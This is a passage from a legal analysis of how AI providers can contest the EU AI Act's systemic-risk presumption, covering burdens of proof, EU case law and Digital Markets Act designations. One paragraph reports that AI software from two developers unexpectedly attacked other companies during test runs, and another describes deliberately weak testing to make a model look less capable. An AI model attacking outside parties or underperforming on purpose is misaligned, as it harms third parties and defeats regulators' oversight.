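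Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, see this as a flaw in the law's concept of systemic risk. They warn that the compute threshold may classify computationally intensive models as systemic risks even if society makes little use of them, and miss smaller models embedded in critical infrastructure. Contesting the classification could in principle correct the first error, but on the Commission's reading it rarely would, because limited use alone does not rule out serious harm. A misclassified provider would do better to show that its model is behind its competitors' models, if that is true.

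### Which models count as the most advanced

The European Commission judges each model's capabilities against those of the most advanced models at the time of notification, so the standard rises as those models improve. A provider could therefore fail to rebut the presumption for a model one year and succeed for the same model two years later.

The date of comparison is awkward for a company that notifies before training. If the Commission applies its guidelines literally, it will compare the abilities the company forecasts for July with those of the leading models in March, so stronger models that competitors release in between would not help the company's case.

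Several parts of the comparison are also undefined. The Commission has not fixed how many models count as the most advanced or which benchmarks it will use, since it has left the technical criteria to future delegated acts. The definition leaves open whether a model must match the leaders in most abilities or only one. Hacker and colleagues report that earlier scholars criticised the undefined benchmarks for "high-impact" capability because they could lead to uneven and politically influenced decisions about which models qualify. They also argue that many kinds of models can cause large-scale manipulation and discrimination, so it is unclear why such harms should count as systemic only when the most advanced models cause them. This is a sound criticism of the Act, but it does not help a provider contest its classification. The provider benefits from the narrow definition because it excludes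 models that trail the leaders, even if they can do harm.

The Commission also considers how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold, as a sign of how close the model is to the frontier. A provider whose model was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations therefore starts in a better position to contest the classification than one whose model used 3 × 10^25.

A model can be well above the threshold and still far from the frontier. A run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP is three times the threshold, which counts against the provider, but it is only about a fifteenth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, which suggests that the model is far from the frontier. When the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, the distance above the threshold still gave a rough idea of how close a model was to the leaders. This distance becomes less informative as the largest runs grow and the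 threshold stays the same. The model's compute as a share of the largest known run would be a better measure, but nobody outside the leading companies knows that figure precisely.

### Models with a plausible case

The most natural candidate is a general-purpose language model whose developer used a lot of compute inefficiently. Imagine a public consortium that trains a model on twenty of Europe's smaller languages. It has only 5 trillion tokens of text, so it trains on all of it five times. With 100 billion parameters, the formula 6 × P × D gives

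6 × 10^11 × 2.5 × 10^13 = 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

which triggers the presumption. A single pass over the text would have taken 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. Repeated text generally teaches a model less than new text, so the consortium can expect a weaker model than its compute suggests.

The consortium's submission would give the number of parameters and tokens, explain the repetition, and compare its trial models' scores with those of the leading models on common tests. The Commission would weigh the low forecast scores against the fact that the model exceeds the threshold by 50%. If the forecast scores were far enough below the leaders' that later improvements would not close the gap, the consortium should have a good chance of succeeding.

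A less obvious problem, however, is that the consortium's model might be the best in the world at Latvian or Maltese. If matching or exceeding the leaders in one ability is enough to meet the definition, the consortium's specialisation works against it. That would be a strange result, since lawmakers were hardly worried about skill in a small language. The consortium could argue that the definition refers to general ability, but it could not cite a decision in support.

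The consortium would also gain more than most providers from a successful challenge. The Act exempts providers of open-source models from several documentation duties under certain conditions, but not if the model is classified as systemic-risk. If the consortium releases its model openly, success would end the systemic-risk obligations and could also restore the exemption.

Other plausible cases arise from the way the Commission counts compute. A provider that merges two models must add their totals together, and one that generates synthetic data must count the samples it discards. Suppose a provider uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to update a model's parameters and another 6 × 10^24 to generate non-public data, of which it discards nine-tenths. The total is 1.2 × 10^25, but the model may be no better than others trained with much less compute. The provider can cite the breakdown of its own estimate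 as evidence. But keeping only the best tenth of the data could also have made the model unusually good, so the provider would also need test results.

A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, so its provider has nothing to rebut. The capability argument matters for models that are broad enough to be general-purpose but well behind the leaders overall. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a video generator that makes better films than any competitor but cannot write software or answer questions about chemistry. The model lacks most of the abilities of the most advanced models of every kind, but the company would have to persuade the Commission to compare it with those models rather than with other video generators. If that failed, the company could still try the no-risk argument, but someone might use realistic fake videos for large-scale manipulation.

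### What a decision changes

The obligations apply while the European Commission considers the company's challenge, and they continue if the Commission rejects it. If the Commission accepts the challenge, the obligations end on the day the company learns of the decision, but the company is still responsible for any obligations it had before that day.

If the Commission accepts the arguments of the company whose run passes the threshold on 1 May, and does so on 1 September, the company will still have had systemic-risk obligations for 123 days. If it ignored them because it expected to win, it broke them, and under the July 2026 procedural rules the Commission has five years to impose a fine. Those rules also let the Commission order urgent interim measures before it opens proceedings. If there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows an infringement, it can keep a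 model off the market. In practice a provider has to comply while it argues, and the cost of complying reduces what it can gain from contesting.

After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially or are going to, or if it learns that the decision rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission may then turn the acceptance into a rejection. This matters most for providers that argued from forecasts. If a provider told the Commission to expect a score of 75% and the finished model scores 90%, the main fact behind the acceptance has changed, and the provider must report it whether it underestimated the model by mistake or on purpose.

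The system depends heavily on the provider reporting such changes, though the Commission may also learn of them from others. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other providers' models. An engineer who knows that a model performs far better than the Commission was told could use the whistleblower tool.

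Even if the Commission accepts a provider's arguments, it can still designate the model later under the separate criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which cover more than compute. The provider can be sure only that the presumption no longer applies on the facts it reported.

### The record so far

Providers of new models above the threshold have had to notify the Commission since 2 August 2025. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to trade secret protection. As of 4 December 2026, neither the list nor any decision accepting or rejecting a provider's arguments appeared to be public. The number of notifications the Commission has received is not public either.

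A provider could have contested a classification, and won or lost, without outsiders knowing. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish the list of models but not its decisions on providers' arguments, and EU SEND keeps the submissions confidential. A provider preparing arguments today has no public case from which to learn how large a gap in test scores is enough.

The European Commission describes its contact with providers in general terms in a FAQ. According to the FAQ, the AI Office has received information since 2025 and held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers of the most advanced models. Most of these providers have also signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that sets out how to meet the obligations. Companies that have signed and begun to follow the code have less to gain from arguing that the systemic-risk obligations do not apply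 to them.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a blog of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In serious cases, it can also request that a provider withdraw a model. The firm reports that the office still prefers to start with dialogue and expects to use its formal powers where talks fail to resolve its concerns. Some classification disputes may therefore be resolved through talks before a provider files formal arguments.

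The Commission took its first formal step within weeks, by sending requests for information. Mätzler, whose company represents model providers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms, gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety and security, including independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to the same cap.

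The Commission did not initially name the recipients. In October 2026, the headline of a Swiss news report, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, said that Brussels wanted information from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI attacks. Both companies had admitted that their software unexpectedly attacked other companies during test runs.

None of these requests is known to concern a contested classification. According to Mondaq, the Commission uses such requests to check compliance with the general obligations in Article 53 and the systemic-risk obligations in Article 55. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, so the AI Office must already have decided which providers to treat as belonging to that group, even though it has not published the list.

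The law's timetable may be the main reason for the lack of rebuttals. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The 33 models that Epoch AI identified above 10^25 FLOP date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the 2027 deadline applies to nearly all of those that reached the EU market. They are also the models most likely to have fallen behind the frontier. A provider that notifies the Commission in summer 2027 of a model from 2024 could submit years of test results and ask the Commission to compare the model with the leading models of 2027. If rebuttals ever become common, it will probably be then, unless companies withdraw their old models first.

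This argument can be commercially uncomfortable for companies with newer models. A company that spent tens of millions of dollars on a training run would have to tell a regulator that the result is well behind its competitors. The submission is confidential, but the Commission could compare it with the company's public advertising. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, has made a similar point about risk. cash.ch quotes her as suggesting that companies' warnings about the dangers of AI could be part of their marketing, and adding that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

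### The route to the EU courts

A provider that loses before the Commission can ask the General Court to annul the decision under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It must file within two months of receiving the decision, plus a short standard extension. It can't challenge the draft letter, which is only a preparatory step. The court could annul a rejection because the Commission misread the Act, failed to hear the provider or gave inadequate reasons, but it would not itself decide that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission would have to decide again in line with the judgment. Either side could appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

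Technical findings are also harder for the provider to contest, because EU judges traditionally leave the Commission considerable discretion in complex technical assessments and look mainly for manifest errors. Deciding whether a model is among the most advanced is such an assessment. But the judges would decide for themselves what "most advanced" means, including whether one leading ability is enough, because that is a question of law. The consortium with the Latvian model or the maker of the video generator would therefore have a better chance disputing the term's meaning than the technical assessment.

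Under Article 278 of the Treaty, going to court does not suspend the obligations either, unless the judges order it. To get such an order, a provider must show urgency, which usually means serious and irreparable harm. The cost of testing a model and writing reports would be hard to present as such harm. The judges have more power over fines, which the AI Act lets them cancel, reduce or increase. A provider can't use a long lawsuit to run out the five-year period for imposing a fine, because that period stops running while a case about the decision is before the EU courts.

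Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to reply, but the provider has a remedy if the Commission never answers. Under Article 265 of the Treaty, the provider can formally call on the Commission to act. If the Commission has not taken a position within two months, the provider has another two months to bring a case for failure to act. A judgment in its favour would only oblige the Commission to decide, and the Commission could still reject the provider's arguments. In the meantime, the provider would have to keep evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents.

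## Who must produce evidence and who must persuade

When a provider contests its classification, the test results will often be mixed. The outcome then depends on which side loses if the evidence is balanced. American lawyers have argued for more than a century about how presumptions affect this. Their two main answers make the AI Act's wording easier to analyse, though they do not bind an EU court.

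### Thayer and Morgan

The answers are named after two American evidence scholars, James Bradley Thayer, who wrote in the 1890s, and Edmund Morgan, who wrote in the 1930s. Both views require a party facing a presumption to produce evidence against it or lose the point. Thayer's view, which lawyers call the "bursting bubble" theory, is that every presumption should disappear once the party produces that evidence, as California's presumption about posted letters does. Morgan's view is that every presumption should also shift the burden of persuasion to that party, like California's presumption about marriages.

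The US Congress chose between the two views in 1975, when it enacted the Federal Rules of Evidence. The advisory committee that drafted Rule 301 had preferred Morgan's. In its notes, reproduced in *Rules of Evidence Rule 301*, it argued that presumptions rest on fairness, policy and probability, the same considerations that normally decide who must prove a point. It thought a presumption that vanished once someone offered contrary evidence, even evidence nobody believed, would have too "slight and evanescent" an effect. The House of Representatives proposed a compromise in which the presumption would survive contrary evidence and count as evidence itself. The Senate objected that presumptions are only ways of dealing with evidence, and its version became law. Under Rule 301, the party facing the presumption must produce evidence, but the burden of persuasion stays with whoever had it originally.

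According to *Federal Rule 301*, courts and commentators regard the result as essentially Thayer's view. The bar for displacing the presumption is low. Under *Idaho Rules of Evidence Rule 301*, which also shifts only the burden of production, the evidence must be enough for reasonable minds to conclude that the presumed fact does not exist, but it need not convince the decision-maker. Even after the presumption is displaced, a federal judge may tell the jury that it can infer the presumed fact from the fact that triggered the presumption.

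Delaware rejected the federal version. Under *Del. R. Evid. 301*, the party opposing a presumption must prove that the presumed fact is more probably false than true. Indiana shifts only the burden of production, but under *Indiana Rules of Evidence Rule 301* a presumption has "continuing effect" even after the opponent introduces contrary evidence. According to the official commentary on Hawaii's *Rule 302*, Thayer's view is the most widely adopted in the United States.

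### How EU courts treat rebuttable presumptions

The best-known EU presumption comes from competition law and concerns parent companies. The leading case is the Court of Justice's *Akzo Nobel & Ors v Commission* (2009). Subsidiaries of Akzo Nobel, a Dutch chemicals group, had joined a cartel in choline chloride, a vitamin used mainly in animal feed. The Commission fined five group companies €20.99 million jointly, including the parent, which had not itself taken part. Because the parent owned all the subsidiaries' shares, the Commission presumed that it controlled how they behaved on the market.

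The court agreed that proof of full ownership was enough. The parent is then liable unless it "adduces sufficient evidence to show that its subsidiary acts independently on the market". Akzo had argued in the lower court that once a parent showed that its subsidiary largely set its own commercial policy, the Commission had to prove the parent's influence in that case. That rule would have been closer to Thayer's. The lower court instead found that Akzo had not rebutted the presumption and saw no need to examine whether it had actually influenced its subsidiaries. The parent therefore carries a burden like the one Morgan described.

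The Court of Justice set limits on such presumptions in *Elf Aquitaine SA v European Commission* (2011). A presumption may be hard to rebut if it is proportionate to a legitimate aim, the company can bring evidence against it, and the company's rights of defence are protected. The company must offer more than unsupported assertions, partly because it usually holds the relevant evidence. But the Commission must explain in detail why the company's evidence was insufficient, because otherwise the presumption would be impossible to rebut in practice.

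Elf Aquitaine, a French oil company, owned 98% of a subsidiary that had joined another cartel, and the two faced a joint fine of €45 million. The Commission had dismissed Elf Aquitaine's evidence as assertions and general corporate documents. The Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision as far as it held Elf Aquitaine responsible, according to the press release *La Cour annule l’arrêt du Tribunal* (2011). Earlier that year, the General Court had annulled a decision against Air Liquide because the Commission gave no reasons for rejecting the company's evidence. The law firm Soulier Avocats notes that the judges in that case did not assess whether the evidence was good enough. Both companies won because of the Commission's poor reasoning, without showing that their subsidiaries were independent.

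Lawyers still dispute whether a parent company can rebut the presumption on its merits. A dissertation, *The Akzo presumption; rebuttable in theory, but conclusive in practice?* (2018), calls this the presumption's most controversial aspect. *Roundtable on Safe Harbours and Legal Presumptions in Competition Law* (2017), the European Union's paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, argues that a rarely rebutted presumption is "working precisely as intended" and that it was therefore correct to presume. That doesn't follow, because companies may also fail to rebut a presumption when the standard is too high, or never try because trying costs too much. Similarly, the absence of any known rebuttal under the AI Act is no evidence that 10^25 FLOP is a good trigger.

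EU law also sets a lighter burden in some cases. For example, the Commission may infer collusion from parallel price increases only if collusion is the sole plausible explanation, so a company can respond by offering another plausible explanation without proving that it is true. The standard therefore depends on the presumption, and a provider contesting its classification has to start from the wording of Article 52.

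### Which burden Article 52 places

Under Article 52(2), a provider presents "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate" that its model poses no systemic risk. To demonstrate something usually means to prove it, and Article 52(3) supports this reading. The Commission must reject the arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider "was not able to demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk, and the model then stays in the class. The provider therefore bears the burden of persuasion, because it loses if the Commission is undecided.

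Article 52(3) joins its two conditions with "and", which leaves a gap. Read literally, it requires the Commission to reject a provider's arguments only if they are poorly substantiated and the provider has also failed to demonstrate the absence of risk. It does not cover a provider whose arguments are solid and well documented but fall short of proof. Such a provider could claim that the Commission is free to accept them. The Commission could answer that arguments are "sufficiently" substantiated only if they are strong enough to demonstrate the absence of risk, which turns the two conditions into one. The Commission's reading fits paragraph 2 better, since the arguments there must serve "to demonstrate" that absence.

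The European Commission's guidelines state that the provider bears "the burden of adducing evidence" against the presumption. This phrase could mean either a burden of production or a burden of persuasion. An American lawyer would take it to mean production only, but the Court of Justice used the same verb in Akzo, where the parent company had to adduce evidence sufficient "to show" independence, and that burden was one of persuasion.

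The other phrase concerns providers that deny having high-impact capabilities. The Commission will assess whether they have presented arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The same wording appears in the Digital Markets Act, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has fought over it in court. Calling something into question means raising doubt about it, which takes less than proving it false, but "manifestly" requires the doubt to be obvious. A provider might therefore have to prove less than Article 52 requires, but much more clearly.

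The phrases do not fully agree, and a court would give priority to the Act. The word "manifestly" does not appear in Article 52. The nearest support is "exceptionally" in Article 52(2), but that word describes how often lawmakers expected such cases, not how strong the evidence must be. A provider that showed its model was probably behind the frontier, and lost only because this was not obvious, would have a good argument that the Commission had added a requirement that is not in the Act. The best reading of Article 52 is that the provider bears the burden of persuasion at an ordinary standard, though no EU court has ruled on the point.

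### What the Commission still has to prove

The presumption applies only once someone establishes that training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP, which the provider usually does itself in its notification. If a provider disputes the count, the Commission would presumably have to prove it, just as it had to prove that Akzo owned its subsidiaries. Ownership can be settled from a share register, but estimates of compute may be off by 30%, so a model close to the threshold could escape the presumption.

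If the provider rebuts the presumption under Article 52, the model leaves the class. Under Thayer's scheme, the dispute would continue, and the Commission would have to prove high-impact capabilities by other means. To bring the model back under Article 52, the Commission would need either changed or incorrect facts or a separate designation, in which it could not rely on the presumption.

Article 52 does not oblige the Commission to test a model before rejecting a provider's arguments. The Commission can reject them because they are weak, without evidence of its own that the model is among the most advanced. This makes its duty to give reasons more important. If judges apply the Elf Aquitaine ruling here, they would probably annul a rejection that said only that the benchmark evidence was "insufficient".

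How much the provider must disprove depends on what systemic risk means. Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary for the classification but not sufficient. They read the Act's definition as also requiring that the risk be significant, specific to those capabilities, and able to spread at scale through products built on the model. A provider would then need to disprove only one of these three conditions. It might show that its model gives an attacker no more help than older models do, so the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. Hacker and colleagues also suggest that a model with near-perfect guardrails might not belong in the class, which conflicts with the Commission's refusal to accept safeguards as a reason for removing a model from it.

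### One file under three rules

Suppose a company notifies the Commission that it has trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It argues that the model lacks high-impact capabilities and submits the model's scores on four tests alongside those of the best model on the market. All figures in this example are hypothetical.

| Test | Questions | Company's model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | 400 | 71% ± 4 | 72% ± 4 |
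| Mathematics | 400 | 80% ± 4 | 80% ± 4 |
| Graduate-level science | 200 | 62% ± 7 | 70% ± 6 |
| Computer security | 100 | 40% ± 10 | 50% ± 10 |

The margins show how far a score might move by chance if the testers had drawn other questions of the same kind. They are 95% intervals, calculated as

1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n)

where s is the score and n is the number of questions. In science, the company's model could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 69% and the best model from 64% to 76%, so the ranges overlap.

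The company's model is probably behind the best model in two subjects, even though the ranges overlap, and level with it in the other two. If the two models were equally good at science, the best model would lead by at least eight points by chance only about 5% of the time. For the ten-point gap in security, the figure is about 8%. This example assumes that the Commission looks at overall ability, gives the four tests equal weight, and concludes that the company's model is as likely as not to fall short of the frontier.

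If only the burden of production shifts, the company wins. Its science and security scores would let a reasonable person find that the model is behind the most advanced models, so the presumption disappears. The Commission must then show that the model matches them, which it can't do with evenly balanced evidence. It may still cite the training compute as evidence, but 2 × 10^25 FLOP is less than a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, so the Commission would need test results of its own.

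If the burden of persuasion shifts, the company loses on the same evidence, because it must show that its model is more likely than not behind the frontier. It also loses if it must raise manifest doubt, because the doubt is not obvious when two tests show no gap and the ranges overlap on the others.

Now suppose the company repeats the science and security tests with 600 questions each and gets the same scores. The margins of error shrink to about four points, and the ranges no longer overlap. The company's model is clearly behind in two subjects and level in two, and the Commission thinks it somewhat more likely than not that the model falls short overall.

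| Rule | First file | After the larger tests |
|---|---|---|
| Only production shifts | Company wins | Company wins |
| Persuasion shifts | Company loses | Company wins |
| Challenge must be manifest | Company loses | Unclear |

The last result is unclear because "manifestly calling into question" is ambiguous. Clear gaps in two subjects arguably raise an obvious doubt about whether the model matches the leaders. But if the model has to be obviously behind overall, the challenge fails because of its software and mathematics scores, no matter how many questions are added.

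The outcome depends even more on the assumption about overall ability. If matching the leaders in a single ability is enough, the company loses under all three rules, because its own file shows that its model matches the best in mathematics. The burden of proof decides who loses when the facts are uncertain, so it can't help a provider when undisputed facts meet the legal definition.

### Heavy or light

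The usual reason for placing the burden on a company is that it holds the evidence. The Commission made this argument against Akzo, and competition lawyers call it "proof proximity". The argument is weaker for AI developers, because Akzo could look up its own instructions, while a developer may be nearly as uncertain as the regulator about what its model can do.

A stronger reason to put the burden of persuasion on the provider is that it chooses the tests and decides how hard to push the model. Companies normally want high scores, but a provider contesting its classification benefits from low ones. It could use poor prompts, withhold tools or stop before the model has done its best, and the result would look like an ordinary measurement. If the provider only had to produce evidence, such results could burst the presumption, and the Commission would have to repeat the tests to expose them.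 With a burden of persuasion, the provider would have to show that it tested the model properly.

The strongest opposing argument is that a negative is hard to prove, since however many tests a model fails, a better method might still uncover the ability. The capability argument avoids part of this problem because the provider needs to show only that its model performs worse than others tested in the same way. The no-risk argument does not avoid it, because the provider must show the absence of risks that the law has not defined precisely. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act uses systemic risk as a stand-in for uncertainty about these models, rather than as a rigorous or measurable category. If he is right, requiring a provider to show that its model poses no systemic risk comes close to requiring it to remove the uncertainty that led lawmakers to regulate.

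Evaluations can so far settle few disputes over whether a model belongs in the class. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major regulatory framework has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms or explained how to verify it. Comparisons between models also become less useful when progress slows because, as Hacker and colleagues point out, it is then unclear which models count as the most advanced. If ten models score within a few points of each other, almost any of them could appear to match the leaders. The burden of proof therefore decides most cases. Placing the burden of persuasion on providers would keep most borderline models in the class, and the threshold would work much like a fixed line. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicts that the threshold will matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it is the only part of the definition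 with an actual cutoff.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let R be the cost of releasing a model that does present systemic risk, and K the cost of keeping a harmless one in the class. A regulator that wants to minimise the expected cost should release a model when the probability that it is harmless exceeds

R / (R + K)

If wrongly releasing a dangerous model from the class is as bad as wrongly keeping a harmless one in it, the regulator should release a model once it is more than 50% likely to be harmless, which is the ordinary burden of persuasion. If wrongful release is four times as bad, the threshold rises to 80%, and a demand for obvious proof begins to make sense. If keeping a harmless model in the class is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and the regulator should release models on fairly weak evidence.

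Nobody has measured R or K for AI models. A dangerous model that escapes oversight could do far more harm than some unnecessary testing, which supports a high line. But the Commission can correct a wrongful release more easily than a provider can reopen a wrongful rejection. Carey also notes that the Act sorts general-purpose models into only two groups, so a borderline model carries the same duties as the most powerful one. These features raise K and lower R, which weakens the case for adding "manifestly" to what Article 52 already requires.

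Cost to small providers is a weaker objection here than elsewhere in the Act. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) warns that smaller companies outside the EU may lack the resources to comply, but it is writing about AI system providers in general. A developer that has spent millions of dollars on computing time for one training run can usually afford to run a few benchmarks with more questions. This is harder for a university or public consortium that received its computing time as a grant and has no budget for lawyers or testers. The Commission could reduce that cost without lowering the standard of proof by publishing the tests it accepts and the margins it considers clear.

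## How the same kind of presumption has worked in the Digital Markets Act

The "manifestly calling into question" test in the Commission's AI guidelines also applies when large platforms try to rebut the presumption under the Digital Markets Act. No decision on a contested AI model is public, but *The rhyme and reason of gatekeeper designation under the Digital Markets Act* (Bostoen and Monti, 2025) analyses 34 platform designation decisions. Those decisions are the nearest available guide to the arguments the Commission might accept from an AI provider.

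### From thresholds to gatekeeper status

The Act imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose services other businesses depend on to reach customers. For example, a gatekeeper may not stop sellers from offering different prices on their own websites. Article 3 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/1925 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) sets three requirements for being a gatekeeper and presumes that a company meets each one if it reaches set figures.

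| Requirement | When the law presumes it |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, with the same service in at least three member states |
| A service that is an important gateway between businesses and users | At least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
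| An entrenched and durable position | Both user thresholds met in each of the last three financial years |

A company that meets all the thresholds must notify the Commission within two months. Once the Commission has complete information, it has 45 working days to designate the company. With its notification, the company may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, "exceptionally", it does not meet the requirements for designation despite meeting the thresholds. Article 52 of the AI Act uses most of the same wording.

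The Digital Markets Act adds a stage that the AI Act lacks. The Commission may immediately reject arguments that do not manifestly call the presumptions into question. If the arguments meet that test, it may open a market investigation, which it aims to finish within five months. The company then has to demonstrate that its service does not meet the requirements.

The Digital Markets Act uses the word "manifestly" in its test for which cases to investigate further. The AI guidelines use the same word, but no investigation follows. A provider with solid but disputable evidence could therefore lose outright, whereas a platform at the same stage would get several more months of study.

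### Services that escaped designation

Silicon UK's *TikTok Parent Loses Bid To Avoid EU ‘Gatekeeper’ Label* lists the 22 services that the Commission designated in September 2023. The Commission also accepted, on the notifications alone, that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not important gateways, although all three met the thresholds. It investigated four more services (Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising business) and decided in February 2024 not to designate any of them.

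Two smaller rounds followed. In May 2024 the Commission designated Booking.com but not the advertising services of TikTok and X. After an investigation, it also decided that October not to designate X's social network. Apple notified Apple Ads and Apple Maps in November 2025, and the Commission accepted Apple's arguments against designating either, according to The Brussels Times' *Low usage of Apple Ads, Maps spares firm extra EU regulatory scrutiny*.

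| Notified | Services above the thresholds | Excluded on the notification | Excluded after an investigation | Designated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 29 | 3, in about 9 weeks | 4, in about 7½ months | 22 |
| March 2024 | 4 | 2, in about 10 weeks | 1, in about 7½ months | 1 |
| November 2025 | 2 | 2, in about 10 weeks | 0 | 0 |

In these three rounds, 12 of the 35 services that met the thresholds, about a third, avoided designation. Companies may not have contested every designation, so their success rate among those they did contest may be higher. Platforms have rebutted the DMA presumption, whereas there are doubts about whether companies can rebut the Akzo presumption.

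Most of the successful rebuttals involved a service that was large in absolute terms but small beside its rivals. Bing had enough users to trigger the presumption but trailed far behind Google Search. Edge and Samsung's browser similarly trailed Chrome, and Europeans use iMessage much less than WhatsApp. The Commission found that Apple Maps had a relatively low usage rate in the EU and that Apple Ads had "very limited scale" in online advertising. Gmail and Outlook.com were not small, but email works across providers, so a business can write to a Gmail user without using Gmail.

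An AI provider would make the same comparison with rivals if it argued that its model, though trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, is well behind the most advanced models. The platform decisions suggest that the Commission will accept such an argument quickly when the gap is wide. They are less helpful to a provider whose model is only slightly behind.

### ByteDance's challenge

TikTok's owner, ByteDance, contested its designation and lost. It notified the Commission on 3 July 2023, and the Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July. ByteDance replied a week later, and the Commission designated it on 5 September. In court, ByteDance no longer disputed that it met the thresholds. TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022, nearly three times the number required, according to *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (General Court of the European Union, 2024).

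ByteDance argued that it had little impact on the EU market because its market value came mainly from China and its EU turnover was low. The court replied that the Commission could rely on ByteDance's high global value together with TikTok's many EU users as evidence that the company had the money and the potential to profit from those users.

According to Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's little piece of heaven*, ByteDance also argued that TikTok had no ecosystem of linked services, that many of its users also used other networks, that it was smaller than its rivals and that its advertisers were barely engaged. The judges were not persuaded. TikTok had grown within a few years to about half the size of Facebook and Instagram, and had kept its position after Meta and Google launched competing short-video services.

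The size comparison that worked for Bing failed for TikTok because a service with half as many users as the leaders, and growing fast, is hard to dismiss as marginal. The equivalent in AI would be a model that is behind its competitors today but improving faster.

The court did not limit companies to numerical evidence, and the Commission itself agreed that a company could submit qualitative arguments if they related directly to the thresholds. But ByteDance had also argued that designating a challenger would defeat the law's purpose by protecting its established competitors. Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling* explains that the judges held the Commission was right to disregard arguments about policy objectives. By the same logic, an AI provider would gain nothing by arguing that regulation harms European innovation.

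The court also ruled that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are wrong. ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a big basket everyone looks small*, ByteDance argued that the lower court had merged two tests, one for whether arguments are sufficiently substantiated and another for whether they manifestly call the presumptions into question. ByteDance wanted doubts to be enough for an investigation. Courthouse News reported that at the hearing in May 2026, ByteDance's lawyers said the presumptions were catching fast-growing challengers as well as entrenched companies. The Commission replied that the law was meant to stop platforms before they became untouchable.

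Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the court, recommended on 15 October 2026 that it dismiss the appeal. *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) reports his view that a company's arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". But Biondi read the law as requiring the Commission to investigate whenever a company meets that standard, although the text says only that the Commission "may" do so. The judges follow such opinions in about four out of five cases and were expected to rule in the coming months, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*.

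If the Commission applied Biondi's standard to AI models, a provider with mixed test results would probably fail to rebut the presumption. For example, if its model trailed the leaders in science and security but matched them in mathematics, the mathematics results would be an easily identifiable weakness in its case for leaving the class.

The "high degree of plausibility" standard from the ByteDance ruling probably does not apply to AI models, because Article 52 of the AI Act omits the word "manifestly". Schrepel searched 1,061 EU judgments for the phrase and found it only in that ruling, so it isn't a general rule that would automatically apply to AI providers. Both laws contain the word "exceptionally", but this gives the Commission little help, because Biondi called the General Court's use of the word "unfortunate". The platform cases show AI providers what the Commission is likely to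 demand on this point, but do not settle whether it is entitled to demand it.

The standard is controversial even for platforms. A critic on the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2024) described the reversed burden of proof and the high evidentiary standard as limits on the rights of the defence. Schrepel objects that a company has more chances to respond under ordinary competition law, where the authority must prove an infringement and the company can offer new evidence in court.

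The appeal was still undecided more than three years after the designation. ByteDance has had to comply in the meantime because the General Court refused in February 2024 to suspend the decision. TikTok is still much the same service, but an AI provider that waited as long for a final judgment would probably have replaced the disputed model.

### Other ways to fight a designation

Some companies dispute what should count as a single service. Apple argued that the versions of the App Store on its different devices were separate services, which would have split its users among them. In July 2026 the General Court disagreed because all the versions connect app developers with users, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). AI providers could have a similar dispute over what counts as a single model, since the Commission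 adds a provider's later training to the compute of the original run. Meta partly won a case concerning the same law, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026).

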